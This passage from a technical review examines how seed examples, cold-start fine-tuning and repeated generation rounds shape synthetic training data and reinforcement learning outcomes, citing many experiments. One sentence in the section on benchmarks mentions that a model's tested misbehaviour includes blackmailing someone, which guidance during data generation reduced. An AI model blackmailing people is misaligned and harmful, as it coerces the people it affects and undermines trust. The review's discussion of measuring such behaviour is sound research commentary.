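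That gives 15 comparisons, and clustered seeds have the higher average score in only six. On average they trail random seeds by about 0.15 points, which is effectively no difference. Shen and colleagues emphasise that scores with clustered seeds improve steadily as the set grows, while scores with random seeds are erratic. This steady rise appears on three of the four datasets outside medicine, but on all three the clustered seeds start below the random ones. Quadrupling the number of random seeds also had no consistent effect, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.5.

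The source of the seeds has a clearer effect, at least on some tests. Li and colleagues took seeds from three sources while keeping their method the same: Open Assistant, a collection of conversations unlike their main test; Alpaca GPT-4, their usual source, which resembles the test; and AlpacaEval, the test itself. Llama3-8B-Instruct generated 10,000 examples from each, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B on them.

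AlpacaEval uses a model to judge which of two answers is better. The fine-tuned models beat a baseline trained on ordinary *Self-Instruct*-style data in 54.8%, 58.6% and 61.4% of comparisons respectively. The last figure is partly due to taking seeds from the test. Even without that figure, a closer match between seeds and test raised the win rate by almost four points, from 54.8% to 58.6%.

The differences on general benchmarks were slight. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 62.86 and 62.93. The spread was less than one point on three other tests and 2.4 points on GSM8K, where the seeds from AlpacaEval again produced the highest score. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that their method is robust to the choice of seeds, and that seems right for tests of knowledge.

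Deng and colleagues found similar robustness in mathematics. They took seeds from either GSM8K or MATH and tested on both. Compared with seeds from the dataset being tested, seeds from the other dataset lowered the score by 0.2 points on GSM8K and 0.9 on MATH. But the raw data contained problems from both datasets in either case, so no subject was missing. Assuming that school problems can seed competition problems would be riskier when the generator has to invent the problems itself.

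Developers could also choose seeds for their usefulness as training examples. Li and colleagues estimated this for each generated example by training the student model on it for one step and measuring how much the student's loss fell on a reference set. They then used the most helpful half as seeds for another batch. The resulting model won only 48.1% of its comparisons with the baseline, and it scored 25.2 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compared with the baseline's 31.9. Apparently, examples that are useful for training are not always good seeds. Perhaps the selected examples were too similar, although the experiment can't confirm this.

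### Difficulty

Difficulty matters most when the generated questions will be used for reinforcement learning. Under the formula for advantages given earlier, a model may learn nothing from a question that it always gets wrong or always gets right. Developers therefore want questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

Goel, Udathu and colleagues (2026), in *S3-R1*, looked for such questions while training a model to answer by searching through documents. Their questions require facts from several documents at once. They first trained a model on an existing dataset, Musique, and had it attempt each question five times. They scored every attempt on its word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and then calculated

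score of the question = mean of the five attempts − variance of the five attempts.

The 10,000 questions with the lowest scores became the seeds. Subtracting the variance from the mean makes questions on which the model is erratic more likely to be chosen. If all five attempts at a question score 0.2, the result is 0.2. If two attempts are perfect and three score 0, the mean is 0.4 and the variance 0.3, so the result is 0.1. The erratic question therefore ranks as harder, even though the model does better on it on average.

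For each seed, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the question, the documents behind it and a few other hard questions as examples, and had to write a new question unlike the original. It then answered the new question twice, once from the correct documents and once from 40 documents returned by a keyword search. The researchers kept the question if the two answers were similar enough. This removed questions that the search tool could never help with, so the hard seeds led to a training set of intermediate difficulty.

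The generated questions helped more on unfamiliar benchmarks than on Musique, where the seeds came from. Goel and colleagues compared training with and without the generated questions, counting a test question as solved if any of eight attempts was right. With the generated questions, the share solved rose from 44.8% to 46.0% on Musique. On three other benchmarks it rose from 52.1% to 60.5%, from 66.3% to 69.4%, and from 57.6% to 59.9%. This comparison shows that the whole procedure is useful, but not how much of the gain comes from starting with hard seeds.

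### Format

Changes in format have had some of the largest effects. All the examples in the main dataset of Honovich and colleagues followed the strict layout of the seeds. The researchers then had a model reword the instructions in a freer style and trained T5 on both versions together. Scores rose from 16.0 to 28.1 on BIG-bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and from 42.0 to 50.7 on LMentry, a test of basic language skills. The score fell from 51.9 to 49.3 on the benchmark that had supplied the seeds.

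This is probably because T5 had become too dependent on the seeds' layout, which helped only on tests with the same layout. The enlarged dataset was almost four times the size of the original, but the rewording still helped on LMentry when the researchers compared datasets of equal size.

Ahmad and colleagues had a model follow a few examples in the prompt to convert programming exercises from plain English into unfinished code for the student to complete. The plain English exercises worked better on all four benchmarks, by an average of 3.8 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. That is about twice the effect of changing from the small seed set to the large one. One of the benchmarks was HumanEval, whose problems are unfinished code, so matching a test's format does not guarantee a higher score, and developers have to try the alternatives.

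Both experiments changed the format after generation, so they are only indirect evidence about seeds. Still, a generator that copies the layout of its examples as closely as text-davinci-002 did will pass on the seed writer's format, even if the writer didn't choose it deliberately.

### Generation without seeds

It may be possible to omit the seeds if generators get most of their content from elsewhere. Shen and colleagues compared seeded methods and also built a method that uses no seed pairs and no stronger model. It splits raw text into paragraphs and treats those with a question mark as questions and the rest as answers. A model then rewrites both in a tidier form.

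Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B then train each other. The first copy answers the real questions, and the second learns to recover each question from the invented answer. The second copy then writes questions for the real answers, and the first learns to recover each answer from the invented question. Each copy reads invented text but learns to produce real text, so mistakes in the invented text should do less damage than if the copies were trained to imitate it.

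This method beat the best seeded version by 1.0 to 3.0 points on four of the five datasets and was 0.2 points behind on the medical dataset. With an optional filter that drops the 5% of examples the models are worst at reconstructing, it was ahead on all five.

The comparison changes the training procedure as well as the seeds, so it does not prove that the seeds limited the other methods. The researchers also made three of the datasets by hiding one half of each pair in existing question-and-answer sets, so the text already had roughly the right form. Ordinary WikiHow articles were a harder test, and the lead on them was 1.0 points without the filter and 1.4 with it.

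Without seed examples, people still made some of the same decisions through rules and prompts, which someone has to check. They wrote the question-mark rule and the rewriting prompts, one of which includes an instruction to write a clear question in a natural tone. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can fail on stories and explanations that contain no explicit questions.

### Lucky draws and blunt tests

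Most of these experiments tried only one draw of seeds for each condition. Deng and colleagues repeated the draw for 20 seeds but not for 5, where results should vary more because each example has more weight. They also describe two of their three sets as "re-sampled from 20 seeds", so it is unclear how much the sets overlap. Their results were stable across the three sets, which is encouraging, but three sets that may overlap would probably miss a problem that occurs in one draw out of ten.

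The five seed sets tested by Honovich and colleagues show that relying on a single set can be misleading. Repeated training runs on the same set typically differed by a few tenths of a point, or about one point for the weak set, while the standard deviation between sets was about 2.1 points. If the researchers had used only one set, they would have had a one in five chance of picking the weak one, and repeating the training would not have revealed the problem. In the other studies, a difference of one or two points between seed sets could easily be luck.

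A benchmark can also fail to register a change. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 10,000 examples from their usual seeds, which raised its MMLU score from 62.15 to 62.93. Since the entire dataset added less than one point, its seeds could hardly have added more. The same fine-tuning raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 3.4% to 58.6%, and the choice of seeds made the most difference on this benchmark. AlpacaEval scores whole answers, so it can detect changes in style and helpfulness that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, cannot.

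Changes in values are even harder to detect with these tests. Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced their model's misbehaviour by using a short paragraph of guidance while generating training answers. Every accuracy benchmark mentioned here could miss a difference like that, because none of them puts a model in a situation where it could blackmail someone.

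## Seeds used to fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning

Cold-start data works mainly by changing which answers a model attempts. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the attempts that score well, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never makes a good one. Most experiments since 2025 suggest that the layout, reasoning habits and variety of the examples matter more than whether their answers are right. Differences between competent seed sets can shrink or disappear when reinforcement learning runs long enough.

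### What reinforcement learning can reward

Under the formula for advantages, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, give the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure:

P(mixed) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ,

where p is the model's chance of solving the question in one attempt and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the chance is 99% if p is 50%, 57% if p is 10%, 8% if p is 1%, and 0.8% if p is 0.1%. A cold start that raises p from 0.1% to 1% on some kind of question hardly changes the model's average score, but it gives reinforcement learning about ten times as many useful groups.

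Two models with the same average accuracy can therefore produce very different numbers of mixed groups. If a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, it scores 50% and produces no mixed groups. Nearly all groups are mixed for a model that also scores 50% but does so by solving each question half of the time.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the quality of fine-tuning therefore sets a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. A model that scores zero on a short test may still succeed once in several hundred attempts, and a model with a lower score after fine-tuning can overtake one with a higher score during reinforcement learning.

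Developers also use a cold start to steady the early phase of training. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Base mixed languages and wrote irrelevant text when reinforcement learning began without one. To avoid copying a stronger model, the researchers had the base model write its own examples, filtered them and fine-tuned it on 2,000 of them. Because the examples came from the model itself, they could hardly have added new abilities. Presumably they made its better behaviour more consistent.

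About half of the research-agent papers compared in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) skip fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, known as a cold start, for simplicity. Those that include it report steadier early training and faster progress.

### Two small models and a number puzzle

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines why reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

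The researchers trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with four attempts per puzzle. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a correctly formatted one earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. From about step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

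To find out why, the researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to count four habits in the answers: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning a failing approach), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama rarely showed these habits at any stage.

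This was only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues tried to give Llama the habits. They made seven small fine-tuning sets, which they called priming datasets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions for five. One of these five sets combined all four habits, one had only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one other habit. Claude's system prompt named the permitted habits and prohibited the rest. Claude attempted 1,200 puzzles for each of these sets, and the researchers used 1,000 for training and 200 for evaluation.

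The remaining two sets were controls. One had empty reasoning, and the other had placeholder tokens in place of reasoning, which made its examples as long as those in the set with all four habits.

When primed with backtracking and other behaviours, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. When primed with either control, it reached only about 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help. Priming with empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had previously developed unaided, so a careless cold start can remove useful behaviour.

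### Wrong solutions with good habits

Claude reliably displayed the requested habits but sometimes failed to solve the puzzles. Gandhi and colleagues made another version of the set with all four habits that contained only wrong solutions. After reinforcement learning, Llama did as well when it had first been fine-tuned on this version as when it had been fine-tuned on correct solutions.

A failed Countdown solution can still contain sound reasoning. It might include an attempt such as (30 − 25) × 4 = 20, a check that 20 is not the target of 32, and a return to an earlier step to try something else, without ever reaching 32. Fine-tuning on such examples teaches the model to check its results and backtrack. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to find correct solutions, which the examples lack, by rewarding attempts that reach the target.

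A reviewer who checks only final answers would reject every example in a set with wrong answers, even though that set worked as well as the correct one. The reviewer would also accept a correct answer with no reasoning behind it, though Llama performed about the same after priming with empty reasoning as it would have without priming. DeepSeek and the developers of SciReasoner both filtered their cold-start data for correct final answers. That filter is easy to apply and removes some bad examples, but someone also has to read the reasoning.

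The result depends on a later training stage that checks whether answers are correct. For Countdown, a program can do this exactly. If no program can check the answers, or if training ends with fine-tuning on the seeds, nothing corrects the mistakes.

Some faults in the reasoning do survive fine-tuning. *HaPRL* (2026), which trained a visual search agent, started with 7,267 cold-start traces. It removed the overlong ones, then another 700 dominated by phrases about recovering from mistakes or by repeated long sentences. Both faults had persisted through fine-tuning and caused endless loops in the rollouts. The recovery phrases presumably resembled the backtracking that helped Llama, so a useful habit can be overdone. Checkpoints with a lower training loss often looped more, so *HaPRL* instead chose the starting point for reinforcement learning by examining rollouts on 20 new prompts.

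### Habits that lasted and habits that faded

When Gandhi and colleagues primed a model with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. But each of the fading habits persisted when backtracking was the only other habit in the priming set, so what happens to a habit apparently depends on what else is in the set.

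A habit can also become harder to see. At first Qwen wrote out its checks, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one expression after another until it reached the target, without commenting on the failures. Counting verification phrases at that point would underestimate how much checking took place.

Habits can also appear without much benefit. Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Curriculum*, had DeepSeek-R1 answer 20,000 mathematics problems and used 10,000 examples with correct answers as cold-start data. They then applied reinforcement learning in two stages, first on mathematics alone and then on a mixture of mathematics, science, programming, logic and other subjects. Removing stages gave these average scores across 16 tests:

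| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reinforcement learning only | 55.06 | 41.94 |
| Cold start, then mixed reinforcement learning | 57.68 | 46.99 |
| Cold start, mathematics stage, then mixed stage | 61.29 | 51.45 |

The cold start added 2.6 points for Qwen and about 5 for Llama. Nearly half of Llama's gain came from one of the 16 tests, which asks what a program will output. Llama's score on that test rose from 23 to 61. On three other tests (two in programming and logic, one on tables), the cold start lowered Llama's score by more than a point.

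Pang and colleagues also counted reasoning habits. On questions about tables, Qwen backtracked about as often after a cold start and mixed reinforcement learning as it did after the full curriculum. But its average score on the three table tests was 3.2 points lower than after the full curriculum, and 0.9 points lower than that of the model with no cold start. The researchers suggest that the cold start quickly teaches surface patterns, and that reinforcement learning on mathematics then makes them useful. Llama is a partial counterexample, because it showed similarly high rates of verification and backtracking on the program-simulation tests, where the cold start helped greatly. Counting habits is still better than checking only answers, but it is a rough guide.

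### Eight wrong sums

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested correctness much more thoroughly. They used OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They sorted the model's own mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or forgetting a step. A program then inserted these mistakes into correct solutions and recalculated everything that followed.

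The researchers varied the type of mistake, its position, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the reasoning, the answer or both were wrong. With one clean set for comparison, that made 361 cold starts. They counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was right.

Before reinforcement learning, the average score fell from 43.6% with clean examples to 13.8% with every example corrupted. After reinforcement learning, the average at every level of corruption was within half a percentage point of the clean set's 60.7%, and the worst cold start ended within two points of it.

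One model fine-tuned on seed examples scored almost exactly 0% before reinforcement learning, so a score of zero does not necessarily mean that a model has no chance of success. The damage was greatest when the seed examples paired correct reasoning with a wrong final answer. A model trained on such examples may only have to relearn the last line.

Misra and colleagues then cut each example down to a simple addition question, one line of reasoning and an answer, all in the required layout. In one version the sums were wrong, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on eight of these wrong sums scored 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for one fine-tuned on full, correct solutions and 35.0% for one with no cold start.

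Right and wrong sums mostly gave similar results, and larger sets of correct sums also beat the full solutions. Eight correct sums led to 60.9%, but the difference between this and the result for eight wrong sums may well be luck, so it isn't good evidence that wrong sums are better.

The model probably learned the layout from the sums. The grader accepts an answer only after a particular marker, so a model can solve a problem and still score nothing. The model without a cold start solved 80.1% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts at each, which suggests that it often had the ability but used it unreliably. Misra and colleagues suspect that training on thousands of full solutions, repeated four times, tied the model to one way of working and left it less room to explore.

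Their result seems to conflict with the Countdown experiment, in which empty reasoning did not help Llama. The tasks may explain the difference. A school problem usually needs a few steps in sequence, which OLMo could apparently manage already. Countdown needs a search through many possibilities, and Llama rarely searched. If this is right, a cold start has to supply whatever the base model lacks, which may have been a layout for OLMo and a way of thinking for Llama.

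Researchers still disagree about how much fine-tuning teaches beyond form. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that ten examples with corrupted content can substantially improve reasoning, and another that trained models can combine simple skills to solve unfamiliar problems. A second survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that in artificial reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning generalised well after fine-tuning on separate basic skills but poorly after fine-tuning on complete solutions. The seed writer's choice of what to demonstrate may therefore matter even if the accuracy of each demonstration doesn't.

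### More examples and more repetition

Developers often choose a cold start by testing the model straight after fine-tuning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and found this test unreliable. Fine-tuning for eight passes through the same examples, rather than two, gave a higher score before reinforcement learning but a lower one afterwards. Training on only the shortest examples also gave quick early gains, but the final result was worse than with examples of mixed length.

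For Llama3-8B, the score after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in the final score. For Qwen3-4B, additional examples greatly improved the score after fine-tuning but left the final score unchanged. Kang and colleagues predicted the final score better from the loss on unseen examples and from the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. The second measure fits the argument about mixed groups, since it includes problems that the model can solve but rarely does.

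More fine-tuning data can also reduce the gain from reinforcement learning. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions by searching a database of linked facts. Increasing the pool of questions from 2,700 to 8,700 raised the score after fine-tuning from 79.1 to 86.3, and the score after reinforcement learning from 86.9 to 88.7. Tripling the data therefore added 7.2 points before reinforcement learning and 1.8 points after it, although reinforcement learning also used the larger pool.

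In *SPEAR* (2026), Qwen3-4B did best when the researchers used about 30% of a mathematics dataset for the cold start and the rest for reinforcement learning. They attribute the decline at higher percentages to overfitting and reduced exploration. But a larger cold start also left fewer examples for reinforcement learning, which could explain part of the decline.

Two papers support larger cold starts. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), on recognising emotions, additional cold-start data still helped after reinforcement learning, and scores after reinforcement learning closely followed scores before it. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends fine-tuning until the score levels off. It attributes its disagreement with earlier work to its use of base models, since the earlier studies used models that had already learned to follow instructions.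 But it also found that overtraining on a set of easy problems sharply reduced what reinforcement learning could add. One of its sets has about 889,000 examples, which makes it an ordinary fine-tuning set rather than a seed set.

### Teachers and variety

The choice of teacher, the model that writes the examples, affects how well a student performs straight after fine-tuning. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on the same questions with answers from different teachers scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on a test of learning from documents. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student. Students copied their teachers' style, including roughly how long they thought, but Kimi-K3's student was not as efficient as Kimi-K3.

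Differences between models fine-tuned on different seeds may not last through reinforcement learning. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) made three cold-start sets from the answers of three leading models: Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. They used each set to fine-tune a small experimental model from the Qwen3Next series, then ran long, stable reinforcement learning on each version. The three versions reached comparable scores on 90 competition mathematics problems. The Alibaba researchers advise others to concentrate on reinforcement learning and worry less about the details of the cold start.

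This is the best evidence that a cold start can be unimportant. However, it compares three good teachers, so it provides little evidence about narrow or badly made sets. It also measures only whether the answers were right, so it could miss differences in style.

Zhang and colleagues compared varied sets with narrow ones, keeping the number of examples and the reinforcement learning the same, and found large differences. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 18 percentage points more of the unfamiliar puzzles when its examples came from twelve teachers instead of one. A puzzle counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was right.

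The researchers then selected for variety directly. A program labelled the steps in each correct solution and recorded their order and frequency as a list of numbers. From one pool of solutions, the researchers chose one set whose lists differed widely and another whose lists were similar. After the same reinforcement learning, OLMo3-7B scored 16.9 points higher with the varied set than with the similar set on kinds of puzzle that were absent from the cold start. Of the questions that only one of the two models solved, the model trained on the varied set solved 1,133 and the other solved 53.

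Selecting for variety gave average gains of 3.4 to 6.2 points across ten mathematics benchmarks even when a single teacher model wrote every candidate solution.

Before reinforcement learning, another pair of OLMo3-7B models differed in the way expected from the argument about mixed groups. The model with the varied set was slightly less accurate on 64 mathematics questions, but it had both successes and failures on 35 of them (54.7%), compared with 30 (46.9%) for the other model. A difference of five questions is weak support for the explanation. The OLMo3-7B puzzle results also come from single runs. The narrow set was deliberately made narrow, so an ordinary random selection would probably come closer to the varied one, although the researchers' method also beat random selection on three public datasets.

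These results can be reconciled with those of Zheng and colleagues. Each of the three teachers in that study may have supplied enough variety. Zheng and colleagues also trained for a long time, while Zhang and colleagues compared models after the same number of steps. Reinforcement learning may also remove a difference in style more easily than it recovers approaches that the model no longer uses.

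### The case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the strongest evidence against the need for a cold start. DeepSeek skipped fine-tuning before reinforcement learning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict exploration. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. Its answers grew longer and began to include reflection on earlier steps and attempts at alternatives. The paper concludes that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power matter more than large-scale human annotation.

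R1-Zero had no cold start, but according to the supplement, its base model's pretraining data included a significant volume of reasoning traces, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. The base model also already solved 15.6% of competition problems, which gave reinforcement learning many successes to reward. Llama-3.2-3B did not start with comparable reasoning habits.

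DeepSeek published scores for intermediate versions of R1, so it is possible to see what happened when it did use a cold start:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold start only | Cold start and first reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
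| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |

The first cold-started checkpoint followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was much worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the weaker mathematics to the small size of the cold-start set. But R1-Zero had been through reinforcement learning and this checkpoint had not, so the gap is weak evidence about the examples.

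The next checkpoint, taken after reinforcement learning, is a fairer comparison. It was still behind R1-Zero in mathematics and science, though ahead in programming and in following instructions. The finished DeepSeek-R1 also scored below R1-Zero on CNMO, with 78.8, and on GPQA Diamond, with 71.5. These results fit DeepSeek's suspicion that a human style of reasoning hurts performance, but they do not prove it, because DeepSeek also rewarded the cold-started model for keeping to one language, and the two models' reinforcement learning may have differed in other ways.

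The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, is more favourable to cold-start data, reporting that carefully designed examples led to better performance than R1-Zero's. It gives R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%, whereas the other version gives 77.9%. The cold-started checkpoint scored 74.0%, so whether it did better or worse than R1-Zero on this test depends on which version of the paper one uses.

### Larger models and other tasks

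Gandhi and colleagues studied two 3-billion-parameter models on one puzzle, Countdown, and took their priming examples from it too. They also continued Llama's pretraining on data from outside Countdown, using 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web text with many examples of the four habits. Llama again caught up with Qwen, while a matched text with few of the habits brought little improvement. The test was still Countdown, though, and the researchers expect tasks such as programming or creative writing to favour different habits.

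A larger model does not automatically have the right habits. The base model Llama-3.1-70B used most of them more than the 3B version did, but it still rarely backtracked. The researchers did not train it with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much rarely backtracking would have limited its improvement.

A cold start also helps outside mathematics. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that recommends products. Adding a cold start raised its ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.541 to 0.564 for musical products and from 0.709 to 0.818 for industrial ones. At a much larger scale, Shopee's developers write in *Each Prompt Matters* that the cold start is crucial to both the speed of reinforcement learning and the model's final ability to generalise, but they do not compare training with and without one.

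The finding about wrong answers is harder to generalize because both experiments that support it used models with at most 3 billion parameters and problems with exact answers. The gap between Qwen and Llama may also be smaller for newer base models, which were probably pretrained on more written reasoning.

Cold starts probably matter most for large models when the task is unfamiliar and success is rare. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* cites WebSailor, an agent that answers difficult questions by using the web over many steps. Its developers compared reinforcement learning with and without a modest cold start, and the model with the cold start reached a much higher final score. Without it, the agent seldom completed a task, so there were very few successes to reward.

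## What repeated rounds do to the influence of the seeds

A model trained on generated data can generate the training data for its successor, as DeepSeek's cold-started model did. If developers repeat this step, they use the seeds directly only in the first round, and the seeds can influence later models only through the datasets generated in each round.

In theory, repeated rounds can either strengthen or weaken the influence of the seeds. If a filter keeps some kinds of output more often than others, those kinds become more common, and a habit from a single seed can come to dominate the output. Without such selection, each new model adds its own tendencies to what it learns, and the output moves towards what the model would have written without the seeds. Experiments from 2026 mostly resemble the second case. Traits from the seeds usually held steady or faded, and they grew reliably only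 when researchers kept training the same weights on preferences.

### Rounds with a filter

Suppose that one of the teacher's twenty seeds about journey times includes a check of the result, made by counting back from the arrival time, and that 5% of the generated answers include the same check. A filter keeps 60% of the answers with the check, because they are more often right, and 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 have the check, and the filter keeps 30 of them along with 285 answers that lack it. If the next model reproduces this mixture, about 9.5% of its answers (30 in 315) will have the check.

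In general, let p₀(x) be the probability that the first model writes an item x, and a(x) the probability that the filter keeps it. The next model then writes x with probability

p₁(x) = p₀(x) · a(x) / Σ p₀(y) · a(y),

where the sum over all items y is the share of the output that the filter keeps. Each further round multiplies by a(x) again, so after t rounds

pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · a(x)ᵗ,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In the example, every round doubles the ratio of answers with the check to answers without it. Their share reaches about 30% after three rounds, 63% after five and 98% after ten. A habit that starts at zero stays at zero, even if the filter would have kept every instance of it.

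Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a version in which a person picks one of K candidates, each with probability proportional to eʳ, where r is the candidate's score. When K is large, each round multiplies an item's probability by eʳ and by a factor common to all items, so eʳ plays the role of a(x). They prove that the process converges to the original distribution restricted to the highest-scoring items.

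The starting mixture therefore still matters, however many rounds are run. It determines which items are available and fixes the proportions among items that tie for the best score. If two ways of laying out the working pass the filter equally often, the formula preserves the ratio they had in the seeds. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the proof to people with differing preferences. The extended proof also requires the best-scoring items to have a positive probability at the start.

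The formula assumes that the filter never changes, that no other data enters, and that each model exactly reproduces the mixture it trains on. Real models don't reproduce it exactly. They give almost any text some tiny probability, so a style can appear that no seed contained. They also learn from finite samples, so a rare style can vanish by chance. A style with a 0.1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 examples, but almost no chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000.

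### Rounds without a filter

If a(x) is the same for every item, the shares never change under the formula. But the formula omits the learner's own expectations, which are the subject of iterated learning, a theory that began in the study of human language. In this theory, each learner learns from the previous learner's output and then produces data for the next.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of Bayesian learners in which each learns from the previous one's output. Each learner starts with a prior probability for every hypothesis and updates it according to how well the hypothesis explains the data, which gives the posterior probability. If every learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the chance of picking each hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever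 data the first learner saw, because the prior influences every generation and the first data enter the chain only once.

Suppose models can write times on the 24-hour clock or the 12-hour clock, with a prior of 0.6 for the 24-hour clock and 0.4 for the 12-hour clock. The seeds all use the 12-hour clock, so the first model does too. Each later model sees a single answer from its predecessor, which is in the predecessor's preferred format 90% of the time. A model that sees a 24-hour answer gives the 24-hour clock a posterior of

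0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.93.

If it sees a 12-hour answer, the posterior for the 24-hour clock is 0.14. A predecessor that prefers the 12-hour clock therefore has a successor that prefers the 24-hour clock with probability 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.22. For a predecessor that prefers the 24-hour clock, the figure is 0.85. Repeating the step gives these probabilities that a model prefers the 24-hour clock:

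| Generations after the first model | 12-hour seeds, one answer seen | 24-hour seeds, one answer seen | 12-hour seeds, three answers seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With one answer per generation, opposite seeds produce nearly the same result within ten generations. With three answers, the chain still approaches 0.6, but much more slowly. Real training sets contain thousands of examples, so the influence of the seeds could in theory last for many rounds.

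Griffiths and Kalish show that the outcome is more complicated if each learner chooses the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one. In the example with one answer per generation, such learners copy the format they see, and the chain tends to 0.5 regardless of the prior. If each answer were in the preferred format only 55% of the time, every learner would choose the 24-hour clock, and the seeds would lose all influence after one generation.

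An experiment by Kalish (2007), in which people learned mathematical relationships from one another's responses, confirmed that chains come to reflect the learners' biases.

### From Bayesian learners to language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, argue that a language model behaves approximately like a Bayesian learner when it generates new examples from those in its prompt, although it does not explicitly calculate a posterior. They assume that the model picks the most probable hypothesis. Their main proposition is that repeated rounds then concentrate on a single hypothesis that the prior favours, unless a filter rules it out. This proposition can't hold for every amount of data, because learners that pick the most probable hypothesis never settle on one in the clock example. It is more accurate as a description of what happened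 in their experiments.

In one of these, a model invented acronyms with matching phrases. Each starting set had 20 acronyms, 2 to 10 of which were common words, and in each round the model wrote 20 more after seeing its previous 20. Language models tend to prefer common words, and without a filter this bias outweighed the makeup of most starting sets. Common words made up 93% to 98% of the final output from the four sets that started with at least four of them, and 44% from the set that started with two. When the researchers allowed only uncommon acronyms into the prompt, the final share was 22% to 50%.

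Another experiment suggests that seeds keep more of their influence when they are used again in every round. Several models had to infer a rule for which objects switch on a light from eight starting examples, then write new examples for the next round. Without a check, the final rules agreed with an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the original eight examples, depending on the model. When a program compared each proposed rule with the original examples in every round, the average rose to between 6.5 and 7.7.

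Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used such chains to find out what GPT-4 expects. For example, they told it a man's current age, asked how long he would live, drew a new age at random between 1 and the answer, and asked again. Across nine kinds of question, the answers settled into a stable pattern after 1 to 11 rounds. Chains of training runs could behave differently, because here each round passed on very little information and GPT-4's weights never changed.

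### Seven seeded traits

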